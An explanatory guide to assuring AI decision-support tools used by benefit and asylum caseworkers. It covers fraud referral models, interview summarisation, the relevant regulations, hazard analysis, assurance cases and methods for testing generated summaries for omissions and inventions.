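# Assurance of AI tools that help caseworkers decide benefit and immigration claims

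## The tools, the people who use them and what assurance means

Public bodies that pay benefits or decide immigration claims now give their staff software built on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of it scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud. Other programs summarise asylum interviews, search government policy or draft questions for applicants. These programs are decision-support tools, because an official uses their output but still formally decides the claim. Different agencies call this official a caseworker, a decision-maker or an adjudicator. Assurance means gathering and judging evidence that such a tool, as staff actually use it, meets stated requirements. One requirement might be that interview summaries include everything that matters to the claim.

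Agencies want these tools mostly because they have too many cases. American government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, according to Magesh, Martin and colleagues' *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), and during the pandemic the share of unemployment benefits that states paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. Casework without AI also often goes wrong, and the same paper puts the share of incorrect denials in the US food stamp programme at 44%. An imperfect tool can therefore be worth having, but somebody has to show that it helps.

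### Two claims, from application to appeal

Suppose a care worker in Colorado quits her job and files for unemployment insurance. In her application she mentions in passing that the ward was short of staff and unsafe. The adjudicator must decide whether she earned enough in the relevant period and whether she left through no fault of her own. The agency also notifies her employer, who may reply that she simply walked out. Where the accounts differ, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one side or both, and the exchange can take weeks. The remark about safety might decide the case, but only if the adjudicator asks about it. Either side can appeal the result to an administrative law judge. Software can draft the follow-up questions.

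A tool can also choose which claims a person examines, either before or after payments begin. In Britain the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. A new claimant who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance, and a model scores that request before DWP pays it. DWP may later check whether a claim in payment is correct, through a Targeted Case Review. It is also testing a model to pick claims for these reviews, with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

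An asylum claim in Britain depends largely on an interview. The Home Office caseworker looks up policy on the claimant's country before the interview, which can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. To write the decision, the caseworker has to review the case and look up the policy again. A summary can replace some of the rereading, and a search tool can find the policy at both stages. A claimant who loses can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*. Judges may use software too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes how immigration judges have been trained on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot that produces case outlines and summaries.

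### Four tools

The Universal Credit Advances model is a referral model, a statistical model that scores claims and sends the high-scoring ones to a caseworker. According to DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model uses live claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. A DWP employee then reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. The employee sees no score and does not know that a model sent the case. DWP keeps the list of inputs secret, but IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that DWP has assured the official monitor of EU citizens' rights that nationality is not a risk factor. In a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department also says that it does not use AI to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation",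 so it evidently regards a check before payment as different from an investigation.

Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) produces a short summary of the interview transcript. It runs on GPT-4o, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text), and all asylum caseworkers have had it since April 2026, according to the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. In an answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris told MPs that caseworkers use the summary to refresh their memory of the case and must still read all the evidence before deciding.

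Caseworkers type a question into the chat window of Asylum Policy Search (APS). The tool finds the relevant Home Office notes on the claimant's country and summarises them. Caseworkers need to open the full note before they rely on it, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). APS also runs on GPT-4o and reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025.

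Colorado's question-drafting tool is a prototype that Magesh and colleagues built with the state and tried on past claims. One model takes the worker's application and the employer's reply and suggests topics to follow up, such as "employer's response to COVID-19 concerns". The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions, and a second model drafts the questions. The adjudicator then edits them, deletes some or writes new ones.

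### How a tool that decides nothing changes the outcome

The Advances model flags requests for an employee to review, but it cannot refuse them. Requests that none of DWP's fraud controls flag are approved automatically. If two claimants' requests contain the same odd detail about their rent and only one is flagged by the model, that claimant has to satisfy an employee, who may refuse the advance, while the other gets the money without being questioned. Flagged claimants who satisfy the employee still wait longer, by a median of one day, according to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). That delay is short, but it affects people who have asked for an advance because they need money before their first payment.

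The asylum tools affect what the caseworker reads. Suppose a claimant says once, on page 31 of the transcript, that police came to her brother's house asking for her, and the summary leaves it out. A caseworker who returns to the case through the summary may write a refusal that never deals with the visit, though nobody decided it was unimportant. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) objects to relying on a human sign-off mainly because both tools write text that the caseworker reads before deciding, so the sign-off comes too late to restore what the text left out. Drafted questions can cause omissions even earlier. If nobody asks the Colorado care worker about safety on the ward, her answer never reaches the file, and a judge on appeal starts with a less complete record.

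The Home Office replies that its tools do not and cannot replace any part of the decision process, and that caseworkers must read everything anyway. Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers have no duty to verify AI output against the source material. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript in March, work from the summary in April, and never compare the two. Summaries speed up casework partly because caseworkers go back to the transcript less, which gives them fewer chances to find a summary's mistakes. The duty to read everything is a real safeguard, but how far it protects claimants depends on what caseworkers do when they are busy, and the rule's existence is not evidence of that.

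### The basic terms, with 1,000 invented claims

Testing gathers evidence about a tool before or outside its use on live cases. This often means running the tool on a reference set, a collection of cases for which experts have agreed the right answers. Monitoring gathers evidence while the tool is in use on real claims, for instance from a dip sample, a small selection of finished cases taken for checking. Human oversight is the arrangement that lets people notice, correct or stop a tool's errors. Its best-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should lead a person to reject it.

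The remaining terms are easier to follow with a made-up example. Of 1,000 requests for an advance, 40 are fraudulent, and a referral model flags 100 of the 1,000.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 28 | 872 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a genuine request that the model flags, and there are 88 of them. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which here is 12 out of 100, or 12%. People often confuse the share of flags that are wrong (88%) with the share of genuine requests that are flagged (88 out of 960, or about 9%). An official defending the model will tend to quote the 9% figure and a critic the 88% figure, and both are correct.

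The model in the table is still better than chance. If staff checked 100 requests at random, they would expect to find four frauds, and with the model they find 12, three times as many. DWP also describes its real model as around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. Readers can't work out the precision from that comparison unless they also know the underlying fraud rate. If a model is three times better than chance, 88 of every 100 people it flags have done nothing wrong when 4% of requests are fraudulent, and 40 of every 100 when 20% are.

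The 28 frauds that the model missed are harder to count, because nobody looks at those requests. Control referrals help with this by sending some cases that the model rated low risk to a caseworker anyway. If 100 of the 900 unflagged requests were checked, staff would expect to find about three frauds, and the agency could use that to estimate how many were in the rest. DWP mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones and says it does this to guard against human bias.

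The table relies on knowing the truth about each request, but in practice the agency knows only what its caseworkers decided. DWP counts a referral as correct when the model flags a request and a person then refuses it. Suppose the caseworkers in the example refuse all 12 fraudulent requests and also, wrongly, eight genuine ones. By DWP's method the model now has 20 correct referrals out of 100, so the caseworkers' mistakes have raised its measured precision from 12% to 20%. If they refused those eight because they trusted the flag, automation bias has made the tool look better. Hiding the score from staff, as DWP does, removes the most obvious cue, but wrong refusals caused by haste or thin evidence still inflate the figure just as much.

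Interview summaries need a different count, because the number that matters to claimants is how many faulty summaries caseworkers miss. If 60 of 1,000 summaries omit or misstate something important, and caseworkers notice the problem in 45 of them, 15 people's cases go forward on a faulty summary. Testing the tool alone measures only how many summaries are faulty, so someone also has to study the caseworkers to find out how many they miss.

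### Three earlier failures, and how far each was AI

Benefit agencies automated fraud checks long before the current tools arrived, sometimes without AI. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) used 51 freedom of information requests to identify DWP's two main approaches. Data matching looks for differences between a claimant's record and records held by other bodies, such as tax or housing data. Risk scoring uses a model trained on past cases. Only risk scoring is AI in the usual sense, and it contributed less to the most notorious failures than their reputation suggests.

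Michigan's labour department began using a system in 2013 to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. The system's precision, the share of flagged claims that were actually fraudulent, was not measured. Adjudicators could have measured it by fully reviewing a sample of flagged claims before the state accused anybody. It is doubtful that the system was AI. Magesh and colleagues call it a model but do not describe how it worked, and automation alone could have done the same damage.

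Australia's Robodebt scheme, which started in 2016, used automated data matching, not AI. It compared benefit records with annual income from the tax office and spread that income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefit. The scheme treated the difference as a debt and left the claimant to disprove it. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the government expected the new system to send that many notices a week. The government later promised to repay 470,000 wrongly issued debts in full. Testing the software would not have revealed the problem, because it calculated the averages as designed. Nobody had properly checked whether averaged income could prove a debt, logically or legally, and in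 2019 the government accepted in court that it could not.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019 and demanded their benefits back, often tens of thousands of euros per family. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The administration used a self-learning risk model to pick some applications for manual checks, but much of the harm came from people and rules. Officials presumed that 80% of the parents linked to a suspect childcare agency were fraudsters, and in 2014 they classed 317 clients of a single agency that way after visits to sixteen of its childminders had turned up no evidence. The 80% was in effect a claim about precision, and the administration had no figures to support it. A review of each family's file would have tested the claim, but parents found it almost impossible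 to get a decision reversed.

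## Deciding what must be shown before a tool is used

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal each rested on a claim that nobody had properly tested. An official could have written that claim in one sentence beforehand and asked what would prove it. Before an agency starts using a decision-support tool, it should begin assurance by writing down what the tool is for, whom it could harm, what evidence would justify using it and who may refuse to sign it off.

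### Purpose, harm, evidence and refusal

Suppose an agency has a hypothetical tool, similar to the Home Office's, that summarises asylum interviews. "To support caseworkers" is too vague a purpose, because no result could show that the tool had failed. A better version would be "to help a caseworker who has already read the transcript recall the case faster, without missing more material facts than before". A fact is material if it could change the decision. This wording excludes, for example, use by a caseworker who inherits a colleague's case and has not read the transcript. The agency must either forbid that use or gather separate evidence for it.

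The list of harms should describe what happens to a claimant. A summary can omit, invent or distort a material fact. If it turns a cousin into a brother, for example, the claimant's accurate statement elsewhere in the file may look like a contradiction and damage her credibility. The harms from a referral model include delay, intrusive questions and wrongful refusal, and any of these may fall more heavily on some groups.

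Whether the evidence for a tool is good enough depends on how accurate casework is without it. Suppose that 15 in every 1,000 decisions rest on a faulty summary that the caseworker failed to notice. The tool is an improvement if caseworkers relying on their own notes and memory would get a material fact wrong in 25 decisions out of 1,000, but it triples the number of errors if they would do so in only five. The agency has to measure this baseline before launch, because few caseworkers will be working without the tool afterwards. It should also set the acceptable error rate before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent a year on a tool will probably be inclined to accept whatever rate it finds.

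Finally, the document should name a person who can block the tool's use and list the results that would require them to do so. That person should not be responsible for the launch date or the tool's expected savings.

### What the rules require today

Several governments have rules relevant to these questions. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act; Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and its AI Playbook for civil servants; Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making; and memorandum M-25-21 from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs federal agencies.

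| Rule | What it requires of or for the human overseer | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Employers support staff in learning about AI, with no guaranteed level | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 | Overseers can understand, override and stop the tool, and have competence, training, authority and support | No. From 2 December 2027 for benefit and migration tools, later for some already in use |
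| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement", or else extra rights for the claimant | Yes |
| UK AI Playbook | Meaningful human control at the right stages | Yes, as guidance only |
| Canada's directive | A human makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Yes, for federal departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained operators, and oversight that allows a person to intervene | Yes, for federal agencies |

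### The European Union's postponed duties

The AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Point 5(a) covers tools that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. Point 7 covers migration, including tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications.

A tool can still be high-risk when a caseworker makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classes software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag exposes the applicant to scrutiny, delay or refusal. An EU agency that ran a model like DWP's Advances model would therefore be running a high-risk system. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application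 is also high-risk.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* exempts tools that produce neutral interview summaries for the file. A tool loses the exemption if it adds anything not in the applicant's statements, assesses credibility or links the statements to the law. For benefits, the Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports, partly because the case handler "must review the relevant information in the reports" before deciding. That condition protects applicants only if case handlers actually review the reports, and the Commission's example does not explain how an agency would show that they do.

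A tool that drafts questions would probably not be exempt from high-risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exempts software that highlights word-for-word differences between an asylum applicant's statements only if it does not recommend follow-up questions, and recommending them is the whole purpose of a tool like Colorado's. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that a final version is planned for the end of 2026.

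For tools that do count as high-risk, the Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the tool so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it appears to present a risk.

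Article 27 also requires a public body to complete a fundamental rights assessment before it first uses the tool. The assessment describes who will be affected, how they could be harmed and how human oversight will work. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a related Commission method for AI researchers with EU funding. Assessors rate likelihood and severity for each right separately on a four-level scale, and do not average across rights. Benefit agencies could usefully copy the ban on averaging, since it stops a low risk to privacy from cancelling out a high risk of wrongful refusal.

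Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III tools on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. A tool already in use before then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities' tools must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a benefits tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design therefore has more than two and a half years to comply.

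Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but the 2026 regulation weakened it. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, and the European Union states that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An agency can therefore comply without knowing whether a particular caseworker could spot a bad summary.

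### Britain, Canada and the United States

The relevant part of Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026, treats a significant decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The person affected then has the right to be told about the decision, to contest it and to have a human intervene. These particular rights apply only to solely automated decisions. The law is stricter about decisions that use sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions, and largely forbids agencies to automate them fully. Asylum files contain a lot of such data, so an agency whose caseworkers approved a tool's output without properly considering it could be breaking the law.

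The Act tells agencies to consider how far a decision relied on profiling, but it doesn't specify what makes human involvement meaningful. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, advises that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, should weigh it against all the available information, and should not apply it routinely. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote the Commissioner's statement that "human input needs to be meaningful", but complain that academic papers, suppliers and working systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

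Older British law also applies. As Counsel magazine explains, the Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that a human is responsible for operating them. Claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. Public bodies must also have due regard to equality, which is hard to demonstrate if they cannot explain how they reached a decision.

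The AI Playbook sets out ten principles for government staff, including meaningful human control at the right stages, but it is guidance with no penalty attached. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI in Britain. Some described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT despite national guidance against it. An agency cannot assure a tool it does not know its caseworkers are using, so it needs to find out what they use before it writes the statement of purpose.

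Canada's directive has the strictest requirements for outside review. It covers tools that only assist a decision as well as those that make one. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels, from little or no impact to very high. At least one qualified expert must review a system at level II or III, and two must review a system at level IV. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. At levels III and IV, a human must also make the final decision. The questionnaire is the weak point because the department fills it in itself, and an answer that understates the system's impact can lower the level.

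The American memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, train the operators and provide a way to appeal. People in the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must accept the remaining risk. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to comply or stop using systems that did not. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover Colorado's question-drafting tool, which a state agency would run.

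Under the EU, British and American rules, an agency has fewer duties if its caseworkers really make the decisions. The EU exempts some summaries because a case handler must review the source, British claimants lose certain rights when a human is meaningfully involved, and a US agency can argue that the caseworker's own reading, rather than the summary, was the principal basis for a decision. These rules are sensible if caseworkers do catch errors, but they give agencies a reason to claim that caseworkers catch them without testing whether they do.

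### Hazard analysis and the Avola study

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm before any harm occurs. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, applied one version to Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine, which means it applies rules that people have written to reflect the law and does not learn from data. It therefore makes different mistakes from a language model, but caseworkers have to notice the mistakes in both cases.

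The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from engineering fields such as aviation. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which may happen even when every component works as designed. The analysis has four steps:

1. **Name the losses to prevent.** For Avola, one was the denial of benefits to an eligible person.
2. **Map who controls what.** The map shows who can give instructions to whom, and what information comes back. Avola's ran from the caseworker and the software supplier up to the city council and national government.
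3. **Find the unsafe actions.** These include a necessary action that nobody takes, such as correcting an error, and an action that somebody takes too late.
4. **Write loss scenarios.** Each scenario explains how an unsafe action could come about and lead to a loss.

In the scenario for the human in the loop, records are out of date, perhaps because a citizen has not reported a change or a database check has failed. Avola applies the rules correctly to the wrong facts and recommends refusal. The caseworker believes the software simply implements the law, so he sees no reason to doubt it, and an eligible person loses her benefits. Testing Avola's rules would not reveal this problem, because the error is in the records.

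A participant from a civil society organisation said that caseworkers might be short of time, and that one who disagreed with Avola might have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. If agreeing requires no explanation, a busy caseworker has a reason to agree even when he has doubts. An agency could find out whether this happens by comparing how long agreeing and disagreeing take.

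In the next scenario, the citizen's complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city did not track error figures. If it also handles complaints one at a time, nobody may notice that 30 people have complained about the same fault, in which case nobody will ask the supplier to fix it.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and de Troya and colleagues do not estimate how often they occur. The eight participants were municipal staff, ombudsman staff and people from civil society organisations. They included no frontline caseworkers, benefit claimants or developers, so the account of how caseworkers behave is informed speculation. The study is still useful as a source of questions, because participants identified hazards that the city's public description of Avola did not reveal. An agency could repeat the exercise in a few afternoons, preferably with caseworkers taking part.

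For the asylum summary tool, the same method produces a short list of unsafe actions. The caseworker might not reopen the transcript when the summary has left something out. Or she might reopen it only after drafting a refusal, when she is looking for evidence to support it rather than problems. A manager might raise caseload targets because summaries save time, which removes the time for checking. Tests of the software or the caseworker would miss this last action because the manager takes it.

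### An assurance case for the summary tool

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a tool to the evidence for it and states what would defeat the claim. The top claim for the invented asylum tool might be: "When caseworkers have already read an interview and use the tool's summary of it, their decisions miss or misstate a material fact no more often than without the tool." Five sub-claims support it.

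| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Few summaries omit, invent or distort a material fact | Experts mark summaries of several hundred real transcripts, including interpreted interviews | A fault rate above the agreed limit, or test transcripts that are shorter or clearer than live ones |
| 2. A trained caseworker checks every output and catches most faults | Caseworkers with normal time limits work through old cases with planted faults, and logs show whether live users open the transcript | Caseworkers miss more faults than the agreed limit, or write decisions without reopening the transcript |
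| 3. Somebody corrects many of the faults that caseworkers miss | Quality reviewers read the transcript before seeing the summary | Reviewers rely on the same summary |
| 4. The live tool matches the one the agency tested | The supplier gives notice of changes, and the agency repeats its tests before accepting them | An unannounced model update, or use on interviews the caseworker has not read |
| 5. Decisions made without the tool were no more accurate | Reviewers check a sample of earlier decisions in the same way | No baseline, or a baseline with fewer missed facts |

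The last column matters because it commits the agency in advance. If logs show that caseworkers no longer open transcripts, sub-claim 2 has failed, and the agency cannot keep using the tool just because the results for sub-claim 1 are good.

The amount of evidence should match the strength of the claim. If experts check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious faults, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious faults is below 1%. If they check only 30 and find none, the agency can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%. A few dozen summaries could therefore look fine in a pilot even if the tool produces a seriously faulty summary for one claimant in 15.

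Sub-claim 2 combines several claims about people, though official documents often present it as a fact about the tool. For it to be true, the caseworker must have attended training, know what faults to look for, have time to open the transcript, compare it with the summary, notice where they differ and feel free to reject what the software wrote. A training register is evidence only that she attended. A policy that caseworkers must read everything shows what they are supposed to do, not whether they do it. Whether training improves the catch rate needs a separate test.

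Omissions are the hardest faults to catch this way. An invented fact may surprise someone who remembers the interview, but a summary that leaves out the police visit on page 31 still reads well. The planted faults should therefore include plenty of omissions, because a test that uses only obvious inventions will overstate how well caseworkers check.

The number of faulty summaries that go unnoticed depends heavily on the caseworkers. Suppose the agency summarises 10,000 interviews and 600 of the summaries (6%) have a material fault. If caseworkers catch 75% of the faulty summaries, they miss 150. If they catch only 40%, they miss 360, and the supplier would have to cut the fault rate from 6% to 2.5% to bring that number back down to 150. An agency that has measured the software's fault rate but only guessed at the caseworkers' catch rate does not know how many faulty summaries will be missed.

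Wilson and colleagues suggest that whenever somebody mentions a human in the loop, we ask what effect that person is supposed to have and whether any work demonstrates it. They call reassurance that fails this test "humanwashing". The term is a bit unfair to agencies that sincerely believe in their caseworkers, though their belief is not evidence that the caseworkers have the intended effect.

### Who owns, tests and reviews the case

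A person who runs the casework should be answerable for the assurance case. For the asylum tool, that might be the head of asylum decisions, who can control caseloads and suspend the tool, whereas a technology director usually can't do either.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles in the EU's code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models: risk ownership, support and monitoring, oversight, and assurance. The code does not apply to benefit agencies, but they could borrow the structure. The head of asylum decisions would own the risk, and a small team would collect the figures and help caseworkers with problems. A senior board would oversee them both. Assurance would go to a reviewer who had not helped build or buy the tool or promised savings from it.

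Testing should also be separate from development. Experienced caseworkers can judge which facts are material, and researchers can design the trial, but the developers should not choose the cases. They may have good reasons to leave out transcripts with poor interpretation or missing pages, but a summary is most likely to fail on those transcripts. The reviewer should then draw a fresh sample and repeat some of the marking.

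Avola shows what can happen without this separation. The city completed its own fundamental rights assessment, a Dutch questionnaire that includes a question about the error measures the agency uses. The city answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them, but nobody can know that errors are marginal without counting them. De Troya and colleagues attribute the answer to a probable lack of expertise or resources, and note that the supplier may have tested the tool rigorously without the results appearing in the assessment. Even then, an ombudsman investigating a complaint would have only the assessment to go on.

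Project teams can also choose a flattering measure without meaning to. DWP, for example, counts every refusal of a flagged advance as a success for the model. An independent reviewer would probably ask for a second, fuller check of some of those refusals.

Agencies depend on suppliers for much of the evidence and often have little bargaining power. Lyu and colleagues report that Microsoft has held more than £1 billion of UK public contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as the next largest supplier. One of their interviewees said councils are "at the mercy of vendors" when they ask for changes. An agency should settle access for testing, notice of model updates and the right to publish results before it signs the contract, because it will have much less bargaining power afterwards.

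Even when the EU's high-risk rules take effect, the law will not always require an independent check, because providers of benefit and migration tools will assess their own compliance. Another gap arises because responsibility for automation bias is split between provider and deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe this split as asymmetric, with a duty on providers to enable awareness of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the agency can decide to give a caseworker another 20 minutes to read the transcript.

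The reviewer also needs the power to refuse. If she can only advise, a project that is late will usually go ahead, and her objections will become a list of things to fix after launch. Ministers or senior officials may have good reasons to overrule her, for instance if the backlog is doing more harm than the tool would. They should have to do so in writing, under their own names, and say which sub-claim they are accepting without evidence.

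## Testing generated summaries and answers for errors

The assurance case for the asylum summary tool starts from the sub-claim that few summaries omit, invent or distort a material fact. Testers should check this before any caseworker relies on a summary. They first have to agree what counts as an error and how much each kind matters.

### Five kinds of error in one short summary

Suppose the claimant whose brother had a visit from the police describes it on page 31 of her transcript, in answer to question 63:

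> I think it was March 2023, but I am not sure. Two policemen came to my brother's house and asked where I was. I was at my aunt's, so he told me by phone. His neighbour thought they were from the security service. In April they came back and took his laptop. I had put up posters for the teachers' union. I have never been arrested.

The tool produces this summary:

> The claimant belongs to the teachers' union. She states that security service officers came to her brother's house on 3 March 2023 and asked where she was (question 41). She has never been arrested.

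The summary reads well, but it contains five errors.

| Kind of error | What went wrong | Possible effect on the decision | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The April visit and the laptop are missing | One visit may look like a routine enquiry, while two suggest that the police still want her | Serious |
| Invention | She put up posters but never said she belonged to the union | If she later says she never joined, she seems to contradict herself | Moderate |
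| Distortion | "I think it was March" became 3 March | Any other date she gives looks like an inconsistency | Moderate |
| Wrong attribution | The neighbour's guess became her own statement | The caseworker may hold her to a claim she did not make | Moderate |
| Wrong or missing source | Question 41 is about her journey | The caseworker has to hunt for the right answer | Minor |

A serious error could change the decision by itself. A moderate error could change it when combined with something else in the file, and a minor error could not change it. Serious and moderate errors both count as material. The grade depends on the case as well as the kind of error. For example, a wrong source would be serious if it led a caseworker to rely on a withdrawn policy.

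Tests should also count errors that help the claimant. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), which looks at language models in policing, warns that omissions and additions can strengthen a weak case as well as weaken a strong one. For example, if a summary leaves out a claimant's statement that she was never arrested, her claim may look stronger than it is.

Other researchers classify the errors differently. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a category called "unsupported specificity", which describes the invented date of 3 March exactly. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) covers summaries of conversations and adds errors about who said what, which two earlier schemes for dialogue summaries leave out. An agency that uses a scheme designed for news articles or reports could easily miss the error involving the neighbour.

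Testers should also record whether a reader could spot the error without opening the source. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) did this for about 7,000 checks that a language model made on 200 applications. On average, 76% needed no manual review because they were correct or obviously wrong (for example, a misplaced digit). None of the five errors in the asylum summary is obvious in that way.

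Severity grades need written definitions with examples, because people and models judge severity inconsistently without them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations and asked pairs of AI models to grade how much particular details mattered. Without written definitions, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With definitions, agreement was 0.66, though some of the gain may have come from using a different pair of models and a larger set of details. A clinician from outside the study who used the definitions matched nine of 12 grades exactly and came within one grade on the other three.

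### Choosing and marking the test cases

The reference set should start with a random sample of recent interviews, since only a random sample shows how often the tool fails in ordinary use. Testers then add more of the cases most likely to cause errors. For asylum, these include interpreted interviews, accounts with inconsistent dates, and claims on rare grounds such as statelessness.

Testers should report the results for these extra cases separately. Suppose the tool makes a material error in 20% of interviews with inconsistent dates and 4% of the rest. If one live interview in ten has inconsistent dates, the overall error rate is 5.6%. A test set in which half the interviews had inconsistent dates would show 12%, which overstates the overall rate, but reporting only the 5.6% figure would hide the problem with dates. The Home Office withdrew 9% of summaries from its pilot as inaccurate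 or incomplete, but Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that we don't know how those errors varied by nationality, language and complexity.

*MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector test, pairs real administrative documents with summaries that people wrote for the purpose. Human summaries contain errors too, so those that staff have already written may not be reliable as the right answers. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The two collections of notes averaged about 11 and seven discrepancies per note. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis, the same kind of distortion as the date in the asylum summary.

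A safer answer key is a list of facts taken from the transcript. Two experienced caseworkers should each read the transcript and list the material facts before they see the summary, because a fluent summary could influence what they think matters. They then mark the summary separately against their lists. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Canadian child welfare notes and found that the models missed case developments that took social work training to judge. A marker without casework experience could miss the same developments.

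The experts then compare marks and discuss their differences, and a third expert decides if they cannot agree. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of language models on legal work, used a similar process. Three attorneys reviewed every item independently, then met the item's author to settle disagreements, and the researchers dropped any item still in dispute. That makes sense for a public benchmark, but an agency should keep disputed cases because its caseworkers will have to decide similar ones. The agency can report the error rate with and without the disputed errors.

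### Running each case several times

A language model can produce different summaries of the same transcript, even with identical instructions. For *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) reconstructed the unpublished Home Office prompt and ran an interview through it a hundred times to show the variation. The reconstruction may differ from the real prompt, but the Home Office could repeat the test with the real one.

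Suppose testers have the tool summarize each of 100 transcripts five times, and two of the five summaries of every transcript leave out a material fact. If the testers go by the majority result for each transcript, the tool passes all 100. But each claimant gets only one summary, so 40% of claimants would have a faulty one. The agency should report the share of all summaries that fail, along with the number of transcripts that fail at least once.

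Running the tool repeatedly on the same cases does not replace testing it on more cases. Five summaries of one transcript all cover the same difficult passages, so the agency learns much less about the variety of claims from 300 transcripts run five times than from 1,500 transcripts run once.

Testers also need to record the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the date, because a result applies only to that combination. Open Rights Group notes that Microsoft's Azure service, through which the Home Office accesses the model, regularly updates and replaces model versions. *govuk chat evaluation*, the published code for testing the UK government's public chatbot, keeps the configuration, test data and results for each evaluation. An agency could do the same and rerun its tests whenever the supplier changes something.

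### How many cases are enough

If testers find no serious errors in 300 random cases, the tool's true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%, because a tool with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). For a test of any size that finds no serious errors, the highest plausible rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

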